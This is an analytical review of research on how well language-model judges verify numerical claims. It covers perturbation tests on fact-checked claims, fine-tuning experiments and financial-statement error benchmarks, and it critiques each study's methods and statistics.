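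The results don't establish that the judges recognise medical names and ignore the evidence. The two medical databases describe their entries in different terms, so the name may be the best legitimate evidence that two entries match. Half of the evidence may also be enough if the other half repeats it. Every pair in this experiment was a true match, so a judge that gave high scores to everything would look very stable. A better test would also remove the evidence that distinguishes two things with similar names.

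In a second experiment, the judges saw a system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and rated how well justified it was. Ravideshik and Kejriwal report that the judges often couldn't tell correct decisions from incorrect ones. The probability that a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. When the judges predicted the match themselves, without seeing a decision, the probability was 0.93 to 0.95 on the biomedical data and at least 0.98 for one of the systems on general data. The researchers acknowledge that predicting a match is a different task from rating a decision, so the improvement may not come only from hiding the decision.

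The low scores may also come from how the calculation labelled decisions as correct or incorrect. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini reportedly accepted 96.4% of the correct decisions, while only 49.1% of those it accepted were correct. The sampling method implies that about 450 of the 500 decisions were correct, because the "non-matches" were random pairs and the system was right about 81% of its matches. For both percentages to hold, GPT-4o-mini would have had to accept more than 880 decisions, but there were only 500. The percentages are possible if the calculation counted all 250 "match" decisions as correct and all 250 "non-match" decisions as incorrect. In that case, a score below 0.5 only means that judges gave higher scores to "non-match" decisions, which is reasonable when most random pairs are obviously different. The judges' scores also correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92,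 which would be surprising if they couldn't recognise correct decisions.

Reversing the displayed decision changed the score by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs. A good judge should change its score too, since reversing a correct decision makes it wrong. Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't treat the change as proof of bias.

Hiding names is more informative for numerical claims, because a company's name doesn't affect whether 150 is 66.7% more than 90. If replacing "Nvidia" with "Company A" throughout the claim and the table changes a judge's verdict, the judge was using something other than the figures, most likely its memory of the company.

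### Using the data without calculating

A judge needs the source data to verify a numerical claim, but having the data can greatly improve its score even if it does no arithmetic. In a hypothetical test, half the claims state a value from a table ("third-quarter sales were 90") and half state a calculated change ("sales rose 66.7%"), with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. Three judges all score 0.5 without the table and score as follows with it:

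| Informed judge | Stated values | Calculated changes | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up values but guesses at changes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rejects any claim whose figure isn't in the table | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Looks up values and calculates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The first two judges never calculate anything, but their gain is slightly larger than the 0.22 that Gemini achieved on LLM-AggreFact. This doesn't show that Gemini can't calculate, since most of those claims are about text and it made mistakes for other reasons. But an overall gain doesn't separate the ability to check stated values from the ability to calculate, so a tester should report the gain for each.

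The most relevant evidence on arithmetic comes from another of Kumar and colleagues' feedback experiments. Llama 3.1 8B attempted 300 school maths problems from GSM8K, got 88% right, and then revised its solutions after feedback. The blind judge saw the solution without the problem, and the informed judge saw both.

| Feedback | Solutions correct |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, blind | 85% |
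| Gemini 2.5 Flash, informed | 86% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 69% |
| Answer key saying which solutions are wrong | 91% |

Even with all the data it needed, Gemini couldn't reliably identify wrong solutions. Giving it the problem raised its precision only from 13.9% to 19.9%, so about four in five of its flags were still unjustified. If precision is counted per solution, flagging at random would score about 12%, the share of solutions that were wrong.

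Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better. When it could see the problem, its feedback raised the share of correct solutions by 5.7 points (4.7 and 6.0 in two repeats). Its blind feedback again lowered the share. The answer key raised it by only 3 points because it didn't explain what was wrong, so Haiku must have given Llama more useful information, such as the location of the mistake or the correct answer. Haiku may have worked this out from the problem, but GSM8K has been public since 2021, so it could also have remembered some of the answers. Changing the numbers in the problems would help distinguish these two possibilities.

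## What judges do when a number in the claim is changed

*NumPert* tested whether models notice when a changed figure makes a true claim false. It used QuanTemp, a dataset of real numerical claims from fact-checking organisations. Each claim comes with written evidence, typically about 500 words long. The researchers removed the fact-checkers' summaries from the evidence because they would have given away the answer, and excluded claims labelled "conflicting". That left 260 true claims and 604 false ones.

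Veracity prediction is a fact-checking task in which a model reads a claim and its evidence and answers "true" or "false". A judge of numerical claims does the same, with the candidate as the claim and the source data as the evidence. But fact-checkers rate the whole claim, including what it implies and leaves out, so a model can read the figure correctly and still disagree with the label. The evidence is also prose that often states the relevant figure, so the task tests comparing numbers more than calculating them. And the claims were public, so a model may remember the fact-checkers' verdict.

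### Six ways to alter a figure

| Change | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Number words | "12" to "twelve" | "12" to "fifteen" |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars" | "1,025 dollars" to "about 1200 dollars" |
| Range | "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" to "between 30 and 40 percent" |
| Random number | – | "100,000" to "423,823" |
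| Negative number | – | "4%" to "-4%" |
| Masking | – | "100,000" to "######" |

The researchers checked the altered claims by hand. They also altered figures in false claims, but the models nearly always still rejected them, which reveals little. The researchers never turned a false claim into a true one, because a claim can be false for several reasons at once.

The main tests covered eight models from 2024 and 2025, three of them with reasoning both on and off. There were three prompts: instructions alone, instructions with one true and one false example, and instructions with a short example of each false change. With instructions alone, five of the models gave these results (in %, with reasoning off for Gemini):

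| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original true claims accepted | 85 | 80 | 87 | 83 | 76 |
| False claims rejected: | | | | | |
| Random number | 79 | 91 | 91 | 97 | 89 |
| Range | 75 | 91 | 82 | 93 | 92 |
| Approximation | 68 | 89 | 88 | 95 | 94 |
| Number words | 57 | 73 | 69 | 84 | 86 |
| Negative number | 25 | 47 | 63 | 55 | 33 |
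| Masking | 11 | 19 | 11 | 26 | 20 |

The abstract of *NumPert* reports accuracy drops of up to 62% for leading proprietary models, but some drops in the full results are larger. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell 74 percentage points, from 85% on the original claims to 11% on the masked ones. These drops are hard to interpret because they compare how often a model accepts true claims with how often it rejects false ones. GPT-5's accuracy rose 17 points on approximations because it rejected 94% of the false ones but accepted only 76% of the original claims. The researchers interpret such gains as a preference for approximate values over exact ones, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 rejects claims readily.

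Masking caused the largest drops, but it is the least convincing test. A claim that Wembley Stadium seats "######" people is incomplete rather than false, but the prompt allowed only "true" or "false". The models often treated the symbols as a gap to fill from the evidence. For example, one claim was that state offices had spent more than "$#########" on vehicles. Gemini found the right figure in the evidence, more than $11 million, and accepted the claim, although a judge shouldn't approve a report with missing figures.

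The negative-number test has only 51 claims, so each one changes the score by about two percentage points. The models often treated the minus sign as a stray hyphen. This failure matters more in practice because a wrong sign can make a company's profit look like a loss.

The models may have struggled with numbers written as words because the errors in those claims were small, rather than because of the format. The researchers made these claims false by raising the figure by 10% before writing it out, whereas they made approximations false by multiplying the figure by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5. In one case, Gemini treated the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor.

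Random replacement, which swaps the number in a claim for a random one, is the cleanest of the six tests. Most of the models rejected around nine in ten of the altered claims, so they were evidently using the number most of the time. But GPT-5 accepted 11% of them, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 21%.

### Rejecting figures that are correct

A judge that rejected every figure would score 100% on all six kinds of false claim, so the changes that leave a claim true matter just as much. These are the shares of such claims that the same models accepted:

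| True claims accepted (%) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 85 | 80 | 87 | 83 | 76 |
| Number words | 93 | 80 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Approximation | 81 | 69 | 72 | 61 | 75 |
| Range | 80 | 55 | 70 | 44 | 73 |

The models had almost no trouble with correct number words, which supports the idea that they had missed the 10% errors rather than misunderstood the words. Ranges were much harder. Gemini rejected 93% of the false ranges but accepted only 44% of the true ones. Since both versions come from the same claims, it got both right for between 37% and 44% of them. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem with number words. It accepted 93% of the true ones but rejected only 57% of the false ones, so it got both right for between 50% and 57% of the claims. The two problems need different remedies, because Gemini is too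 strict with true ranges and GPT-4o-mini misses errors in number words.

GPT-5 rejected about a quarter of the true claims in every row, so the format of the number had little effect on these rejections. The evidence without the summaries may have offered too little support for GPT-5 to accept the claims, or GPT-5 may have applied a stricter standard than the fact-checkers did.

However, some of the rewritten claims aren't clearly true. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), a follow-up study, reused the six changes. In one of its examples, "over 30 million filed" becomes "over 25–35 million filed" and is supposed to stay true. A careful judge could reasonably reject such a claim.

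Rounding raises a similar problem. *NumPert* rounds all but small percentages to the nearest ten or hundred, so 44% becomes "about 40%", which is 9% too low but counts as true. The number-word test turns the same 44% into "forty-eight point four percent", which is 10% too high and counts as false. The word "about" is supposed to justify the different labels, but the instructions didn't specify how much error it allows. *NumPert* also rounds dates to the nearest decade, so 2017 would become "about 2020". The hand check removed invalid claims, but a rule is still needed, so anyone using a judge on rounded figures should state the permitted rounding in the prompt.

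A judge that is too strict about rounding can also distort a dataset. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) generated claims in four languages from 434 tables of OECD statistics. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B (from late 2024) and a large Qwen3 model, compared each claim with the data behind it, and the researchers kept only the claims that both accepted. A filter like this would remove a true claim if either judge treated correct rounding as an error.

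Native speakers then reviewed 317 of the surviving claims and rated 87% of the English ones, 91% of the Chinese, 88% of the Spanish and 66% of the Hindi as good. This review could find false claims that the judges had accepted, but not true ones they had rejected. The dataset's false claims also do little to test how precisely the judge checks numbers, because the researchers made the numerical ones by multiplying the correct value by factors such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2. A system that could estimate the value only to within 20% could reject all of those.

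None of these studies changed the units. "$420 million" and "$0.42 billion" are equal but written differently, while "$420 billion" has the same digits as "$420 million" but is a thousand times larger. Aarnes and Setty acknowledge that their results may not extend to unit conversions, date arithmetic or numbers in tables, which is a large gap for a judge of financial or scientific text.

### Examples in the prompt and longer inputs

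Adding one true and one false example to the prompt made several models in *NumPert* worse at catching altered figures. Llama 3.3 rejected 46% of the false number words, down from 69%, and 78% of the random numbers, down from 91%. The choice of examples may be partly responsible. The claim labelled "true" is that a pension fund has a quarter of a billion dollars and needs $1.2 billion, which would make it about 21% funded, but the printed excerpt of the evidence gives 31.4%. Unless the rest of the evidence explains the difference, this example teaches a model to overlook a mismatch.

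The third prompt included six short examples, one for each type of change, and a warning that the numbers in the evidence might not match the claim. The researchers report that it substantially improved performance on the two models they tested, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3 without reasoning rejected 68% of masked claims, up from 16%. Gemini with reasoning rejected 88% of claims with negative numbers, up from 59%, but still rejected only 26% of masked claims.

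But all six examples were false, and the models also began to reject more true claims. With reasoning on, Qwen3 rejected 95% of false approximations instead of 89%, but its acceptance of true ones fell from 79% to 62%. Across two models, each with and without reasoning, and three changes that have a true version, balanced accuracy rose in five of the twelve combinations and fell in seven. Much of the improvement on false claims therefore came from the models answering "false" more often. A prompt that included some correctly rounded figures might do better.

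The abstract also says that longer contexts reduce accuracy, but the evidence for this is only a correlation. Qwen3 wrote about 876 tokens of reasoning on average when it was wrong and 397 when it was right. For Gemini, the averages were 877 and 635. The evidence and instructions were also longer in the cases the models got wrong, by only 3% for Gemini but by 66% for Qwen3 on approximations. Hard claims may come with longer evidence and require more reasoning. To test whether length itself reduces accuracy, the researchers would have to add irrelevant text to the same claims.

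In the most extreme case, the claim was that about 34,000 veterans had lost their health insurance because of a politician's vote, but the highest figure in the evidence was 23,000. Qwen3 wrote nearly 7,000 tokens, with 198 mentions of 23,000 and 135 of 34,000, and still gave the wrong verdict. With the warning and the six examples, it identified the mismatch in about 200 tokens. It found both numbers each time, so its difficulty was deciding whether the difference mattered.

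### Whether training teaches checking

Aarnes and Setty first repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.4 Pro, on a similar set of QuanTemp claims. It rejected 86% of false number words, 90% of random numbers and 93% of false approximations and ranges, about the same as GPT-5. Like GPT-5, it did poorly on negative numbers (39%) and masking (17%). It was somewhat better at tolerating true ranges, accepting 82% where GPT-5 had accepted 73%.

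They then tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. When they trained the 8B model only on unaltered claims, it accepted 96% of true claims and rejected 97% of false ones, so it would score very well on an ordinary test set. But when they altered the figures in the true claims, it rejected only 9% of the altered claims, and accepted 87.5% of those with a random number. The model had evidently learned what true claims and their evidence tend to look like, and hardly used the figures.

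With an equal number of altered claims added to its training data, the 8B model rejected 97.7% of the claims that a new figure had made false, compared with 62.8% before any fine-tuning, 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of its lead over the two larger models comes from masked and negative numbers, where fine-tuning had taught it which answer was scored as correct. Without those two types, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 90% and the fine-tuned model about 97%.

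To test whether the training carries over to new kinds of change, they left one kind out of the training at a time. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of false claims the 8B model rejected, and the second is the percentage of true claims it accepted.

| Type of change | No fine-tuning | Trained on all six types | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 85 / 81 | 96 / 89 | 98 / 54 |
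| Range | 82 / 85 | 96 / 93 | 95 / 66 |
| Number words | 70 / 87 | 96 / 91 | 62 / 93 |
| Random number | 87 / – | 100 / – | 94 / – |
| Negative number | 27 / – | 98 / – | 67 / – |
| Masking | 9 / – | 100 / – | 13 / – |

The paper's abstract is only partly right that the gains generalise to unseen types of change. The model rejected most random numbers, false approximations and false ranges even when it hadn't trained on them. But when it hadn't trained on approximations, it also accepted only 54% of the true ones. It seems to have learned to reject claims whose numbers are in an unfamiliar format.

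For approximations, ranges and number words, fine-tuning on the other five types resulted in lower balanced accuracy than no fine-tuning, though only by about a point for number words. This comparison excludes answers that a program couldn't read. The untuned model gave such answers to about 18% of the altered false claims, and counting them as errors would make its balanced accuracy lower than with fine-tuning.

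The problem is clearer in a model trained on only one type, random numbers. It rejected 94% of false ranges but accepted only 18% of true ones. The high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that the model generalised successfully, because it rejected most ranges whether they were true or false. Aarnes and Setty describe this as a general reflex to distrust the number.

They also argue that the fully trained model compares quantities because training helped more with small changes than with large ones, but this pattern doesn't rule out that the model was spotting signs of editing. Its accuracy rose by 7.5 points on figures within 10% of the original and by only 2.9 points on figures that were off by more than 100%. They reason that a model merely spotting edits should have gained most where the edit was most conspicuous. But the untuned model was already 96.7% accurate on the largest changes,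 so it could gain at most 3.3 points there. Training removed a larger share of its mistakes on the largest changes (about 88%) than on the smallest (about 62%).

A better test is to change the evidence, so that the claim shows no sign of editing. Aarnes and Setty did this with 5,227 pairs from VitaminC, in which changing a number in one Wikipedia sentence reverses the verdict. The untuned 8B model got both versions right in 84% of the pairs, which is good evidence that even a small general-purpose model uses the number when the evidence is a single sentence.

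After training on altered claims, the model got both versions right in only 54% of the pairs. In 31.5% of them, it accepted the claim when the evidence contradicted it. For example, it accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence gave $24.9 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two figures are roughly equal, which was enough for the altered claims in its training but not for a claim about a minimum. The untuned model also had an advantage because it reasoned at length before answering, whereas the fine-tuned one gave only a verdict. A prompt that explained the mistake recovered about half the loss.

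So the fine-tuning taught a crude form of checking that fitted the test. It carried over to Spanish, where the share of altered claims rejected rose from 74% to 97% without any Spanish training data, although the 74% covers only the 175 of 717 answers that a program could read. A model trained on both QuanTemp and VitaminC got 97% of the VitaminC pairs and 98% of the QuanTemp claims right. However, it was tested only on the two kinds of change it had trained on, and a third kind might show that it learned another crude rule.

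### Audits that combine numbers with other errors

More general audits damage answers in several ways and often report one combined score, which can hide how a judge handles numbers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged copies of them by changing numbers, removing names, shuffling sentences, cutting off the end or repeating parts. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B from 2024, had to pick the better answer from each pair of original and copy. It chose the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili.

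The pooled scores are weak evidence of how well the judge detects changed numbers. If the five types of damage carried equal weight, a judge that guessed on every changed number and got everything else right would score 90%. The judge had no source data, so to prefer "1969" to "1974" as the year of an event, it would have to remember the year or find it more plausible. When the two answers swapped places, its choice in English stayed the same only 63% of the time, so some of its correct choices were probably luck.

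Hassell and colleagues report the detection of damage beside stability under harmless edits, which is more useful. These are their results for school maths answers, with ranges where the two models that wrote the edits gave different figures:

| Judge | Accuracy on original answers | Verdict changed after a harmless edit | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 98% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
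| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 96–97% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 90–91% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

Gemma hardly ever changed its verdict for any reason, so it looks fairly stable. The detection rates aren't specific to wrong numbers, because the tool can also cut off the last part of an answer or break a formatting requirement, and neither change necessarily makes a maths answer wrong. The tool's closest equivalent to altering a figure is inserting a factual or reasoning inconsistency.

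Dev and colleagues tested LLM judges on two benchmarks, neither of them about numbers, by having a model rewrite answers so that the correct verdict reversed. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. On the benchmark of national-security risks, they gave the new correct verdict 50% of the time on average, compared with 83% on repeated runs of unaltered answers. On the harmful-content benchmark, the averages were 63% and 68%, so most of the errors there probably had little to do with the rewriting. Each test had so few items that only the first gap is large enough to take seriously.

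In the medical test by Bagaria and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B judged answers written by a 7B model from Mistral. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs, stayed the same in 44.4% and reversed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. These results suggest that inattention isn't the whole explanation, because a judge that ignored the answers would never reverse its verdict. Guessing would produce 25% correct reversals, 25% wrong ones and 50% unchanged verdicts, which isn't far from what happened. Either the judge was close to guessing, or many of the answers didn't meet or violate the criterion as the researchers intended, despite a manual check.

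A second experiment reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict reversed as expected for 16.8% of the answers by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. For 82% of Gemma's answers, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as not met. Both verdicts can be correct, since an answer that gives no dose states neither a correct dose nor an incorrect one. But a judge that returns "not met" by default would produce the same result, and it would look very sensitive on a test containing only wrong figures.

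## Financial statements: arithmetic errors and formatting cues

Many figures in a company's accounts are repeated or are totals of other figures, so a judge can find some errors without other source data. Panda built FinVerBench to test this, using annual reports from 43 large US companies, mostly for 2024 to 2026. A program took an average of 37 figures from each report and laid them out as a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. It then made altered copies, each with one figure raised or lowered by a set percentage, nearly always between 0.5% and 20%.

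### Figures that have to agree

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). Equity is whatever remains for the shareholders, so

assets = liabilities + equity.

For example, Cisco (2025) reported assets of $122,564 million, which equals the sum of its liabilities ($75,448 million) and equity ($47,116 million).

Other figures appear twice. Net income, the profit left after all costs and taxes, is the last line of the income statement and the first line of the cash flow statement. Cisco's was $10,453 million in both. If a program raised one of them by 2%, to $10,662.06 million, a judge could find the error by comparing the two printed numbers.

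The full benchmark has 1,985 statements, but Panda tested the language models on only 105 of them, 43 clean and 62 with an error. In 24 of the 62, the error made two statements disagree, so comparing two figures was enough to find it. The other errors involved subtotals, figures from the previous year, or a single figure chosen without regard to any particular rule. The prompt included a checklist of relationships and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences.

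### Stray decimals

The altered statements contained many figures with decimals, such as 10,662.06, which would look odd in accounts that give everything else in whole millions. The clean statements had none. A 1% change to a whole number produces another whole number only if the original is divisible by 100, and a 20% change only if it is divisible by 5. Across the six error sizes from 0.5% to 20%, about 94% of altered figures would have decimals, assuming the last digits of the originals are evenly spread. A program that flagged every statement containing a decimal would therefore score almost perfectly without checking the arithmetic.

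Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, caught all 62 errors and flagged none of the clean statements. Some of its explanations compared figures, such as a net income of 101,832 in one statement and 103,868.64 in another. Others cited the decimals themselves as suspicious, such as the ".66" that appeared when the program changed $532 million to $534.66 million.

To measure how much the decimals had helped, Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the statement and tested three models again.

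| | Errors caught with decimals (of 62) | Errors caught after rounding (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 49 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 52 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 41 | 22 |

Claude's recall fell from 100% to 79% after rounding removed the decimals. Some of its detection therefore depended on format, though it still found most of the errors. Claude may have used the decimals more often than the drop suggests, because the drop counts only the errors it couldn't find another way. But a few of the 13 missed errors may have been too small to count. For example, a 0.5% change to a figure of $100 million is half a million dollars, which is within the one-unit difference that the prompt told the models to ignore. With only 62 errors, sampling error alone gives a range of about 67% to 87% for Claude's recall after rounding.

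Rounding changed only the altered figures. The clean statements were the same text both times, so the lack of false positives after rounding isn't a separate finding.

The paper breaks recall down by error size only for the version with decimals. Claude caught every error. Qwen caught all 16 errors below 1% and 42 of the 46 larger ones. A judge that made rough estimates would do worst on the smallest errors, whereas one that relied on decimals as a cue would do about equally well at every size, or slightly better on small errors. Qwen's results fit the second pattern, but it also flagged three-quarters of the clean statements, so it may have caught many errors for unrelated reasons. The same breakdown for the rounded version would be much more useful.

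### Fifteen rules or thirty

Panda also wrote a program that checks 15 accounting relationships, including the two above. On the full benchmark it caught 52.8% of the errors and flagged no clean statements, which is expected because Panda chose relationships that hold exactly in all the clean data. It caught every error that made two statements inconsistent with each other, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors within a statement and 14% of the errors in comparisons between years.

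This recall is for a tolerance of 0.01%. It fell to 38.6% with a tolerance of 1% and to 21.5% with 5%. At 0.01%, the size of an error made almost no difference, because the program caught every change to a figure in one of the 15 relationships and missed all others.

Many of the errors the program missed don't contradict anything else shown in the statement. Suppose a statement lists a company's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, along with a total for current assets (cash and things the company expects to turn into cash within a year). If the total also includes investments that the statement doesn't list, the three items already don't add up to it, so changing the inventory by 5% creates no new contradiction. When Panda added relationships like this sum, for a total of 30, the program caught 100% of the errors but also flagged 100% of the clean statements.

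Panda suggests that a language model with accounting knowledge could catch the errors that the 15 rules miss. For some errors that seems impossible, because nothing in the statement reveals them. This makes Claude's result after rounding harder to explain. The 15 rules catch 32 of the 62 errors in the test set. Even if Claude caught all 32, it must have caught at least 17 others, without flagging any clean statements.

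Claude may have used relationships that hold for some companies but not for all 43, or noticed that a figure was implausible. It may also have remembered the published accounts, a possibility Panda acknowledges. The software could matter too, because the paper lists Claude Sonnet 4 as run through "Anthropic/Claude Code", a coding tool that can normally run calculations and open files. The paper describes an instruction not to use tools, but only for the three GPT-5 models. So the 79% is good evidence that Claude didn't need the decimals to find most errors, but weaker evidence that it found those errors by arithmetic. Recall for each type of error after rounding would help to settle how it found them.

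### Correct sums and wrong conclusions

Most of the other models behaved like the program with 30 rules. These are the results for all fourteen complete runs, with the decimals left in:

| | Errors caught | Clean statements flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Program with 15 rules | 52% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 0.60 |
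| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 0.52 |
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude 4.6 models (Sonnet and Opus) and three GPT-5 models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5) | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

Nine of the fourteen judges flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven of those flagged every statement, so their perfect recall doesn't show whether they can recognise an error.

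Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations to find out why. For Cisco, the model added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory and got $18.2 billion. The statement gave total current assets as $35.0 billion, and GPT-4.1 reported the difference as an error. The sum was right. A quarterly report from Cisco shows where the other $16.8 billion went (in millions of dollars):

7,764 in investments + 3,061 in loans to customers and similar financing + 5,950 in other current assets = 16,775.

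The simplified statement had left these items out. By Panda's count, 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false positives were of this kind, where the model detected a real discrepancy but interpreted it incorrectly.

This case doesn't fit neatly into either checking numbers or matching surface patterns. GPT-4.1 located the right figures, calculated with them and compared the result with the total. A judge that only matched wording would not have found the $16.8 billion gap. But GPT-4.1 wrongly treated the three listed items as if they were supposed to add up to the total, and didn't account for the possibility that the statement was incomplete. As Panda points out, a calculator would only have confirmed the gap. The response format didn't help, because it had options for "error" and "no error" but none for "cannot determine".

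GPT-4.1 cleared two of the 43 clean statements, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway. It described Berkshire's accounts as "internally consistent within the level of detail given", the same qualification that Cisco's accounts needed. But the items listed for these two companies happened to add up roughly, so GPT-4.1 may not have reasoned any differently.

### A checklist that correct accounts fail

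The prompt caused much of the problem. Its checklist included the question "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR (accounts receivable) means unpaid customer bills. For Cisco, the correct answer is no. Cisco's published accounts for the year to July 2025 show that several other questions have the same flaw. All amounts here are in millions of dollars.

| Question in the checklist | Result from Cisco's accounts | Figure it should equal | Reason for the gap |
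|---|---|---|---|
| Does gross profit, less operating expenses and depreciation, equal operating income? | 37,145 − 25,030 − 2,811 = 9,304 | 12,115 | The other costs already include depreciation |
| Do current assets plus property equal total assets? | About 37,000 | 122,564 | Goodwill and other long-term assets |
| Do net income, depreciation and changes in working capital add up to cash from operations? | 10,453 + 2,811 − 1,647 = 11,617 | 14,193 | Mainly pay in shares and deferred tax |
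| Do the three kinds of cash flow add up to the change in cash? | 14,193 + 1,733 − 15,815 = 111 | 68 | Exchange rates |
| Does cash at the end of the cash flow statement equal cash on the balance sheet? | 8,910 | 8,346 | Only the first figure includes restricted cash |

The benchmark's simplified statements don't reproduce all of these gaps. For instance, their two cash figures agree. But a judge that applied the checklist literally would find errors in almost any large company's statements. The largest group of GPT-4.1's false positives, 11 of 41, concerned the formula for operating income.

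Panda wrote a corrected prompt that tells the model not to assume that the listed items are complete, but didn't run it across the models, so we don't know how many of the false positives it would remove. The checklist may not be the only cause, since MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement without one. MiniMax is a poor test case, though, because in the main run its output often didn't follow the requested format, and a program had to infer 73 of its 108 verdicts from keywords.

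Some of the clean statements may also contain errors. For Amazon, GPT-4.1 subtracted tax from income before tax, got $60.9 billion, and reported that this didn't match the net income of $77.7 billion. Panda counts this as a false positive and says that other income fills the gap. However, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) gives Amazon's operating income for 2025 as $80.0 billion, and the tax note in Amazon's accounts, *INCOME TAXES*, gives a tax charge of $19.1 billion. The difference is $60.9 billion, the same figure GPT-4.1 got. The line for income before tax therefore probably contained operating income, which leaves out gains on investments and other income. The real income before tax must have been close to $96.8 billion, the sum of net income and the tax charge.

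If so, GPT-4.1 was right to object to the statement it was given, and Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record includes a missed error. One case doesn't change the overall result, but nine of GPT-4.1's false positives concerned the step from pre-tax income to net income, and the others are worth checking against the original filings.

The sample is also small, and each model was given each statement only once. Zero false positives in 43 statements is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 can't be due to sampling, since they disagreed on 41 clean statements and Claude's verdict matched the label every time. It is less clear what we can conclude about the models from this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version, flagged every clean statement, but it ran through different software with default settings. A judge that has been tested on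 accounts therefore needs to be tested again when its version changes.

Changing one figure at random also differs from fraud, because a company that inflates its revenue can adjust its costs to keep the accounts consistent. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which uses real filings and enforcement cases, describes fraudulent statements as plausible and apparently compliant.

### Calculation errors in longer documents

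He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested error detection in documents where figures appear within text. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, contains 973 mostly Chinese documents from 2025, such as research reports, tender notices and contracts, with 4,123 inserted errors of 15 types. It excludes balance sheets and income statements. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and five financial experts removed unsuitable ones. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the correct error type.

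GPT-4o had the best overall result, with an F1 of 48%. It found 67% of the errors, but only 38% of the errors it reported were real and correctly classified. In one false alarm, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's report for the first quarter of 2025, possibly because its training ended before then.

The scores for individual types of error are more revealing than the average. These are the F1 scores of GPT-4o and the best open model, Qwen3-14B, on four types that involve numbers or dates:

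| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | A project lasting "180 hours" instead of 180 days | 81% | 69% |
| Impossible date | "April 31" | 58% | 71% |
| Figures that disagree | A tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another | 16% | 20% |
| Wrong calculation | Parts that don't add up to the stated total | 9% | 19% |

Both models did far better on errors that look wrong by themselves than on errors that can only be detected by checking a second figure. In one calculation error, the annual demand for artificial hip joints is given as 285,995, made up of 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. These add up to only 276,609, because the last figure should be 10,428. The figure 1,042 looks normal, so the judge has to do the addition to find the error.

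Figures that simply contradict each other were almost as hard to catch as arithmetic errors, so arithmetic is only part of the difficulty. In FinVerBench, the two copies of net income appear in short, labelled statements, and the prompt includes an instruction to compare them. Here the judge has to notice that two passages, possibly thousands of words apart, describe the same quantity. He and colleagues deliberately placed some of the contradictory passages far apart.

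Qwen3-14B's overall F1 was 43% when it reasoned before answering and 27% when it did not. Without reasoning, it caught almost none of the calculation errors, as one would expect if finding them requires doing the calculation rather than recognizing a pattern.

The scores probably understate how often the models noticed a problem, because a model that quoted the faulty hip-joint sentence but called the error a contradiction got no credit. GPT-4o's recall on calculation errors doesn't fit the number of errors implied by the other models' scores, so it was probably tested on a smaller sample. Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents had an overall F1 of 64%, so the task is hard for people too. The students found only 44% of the reasoning errors (the group that includes the last two rows of the table), but about 85% of their reports of such errors were correct, compared with 28%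 of GPT-4o's.

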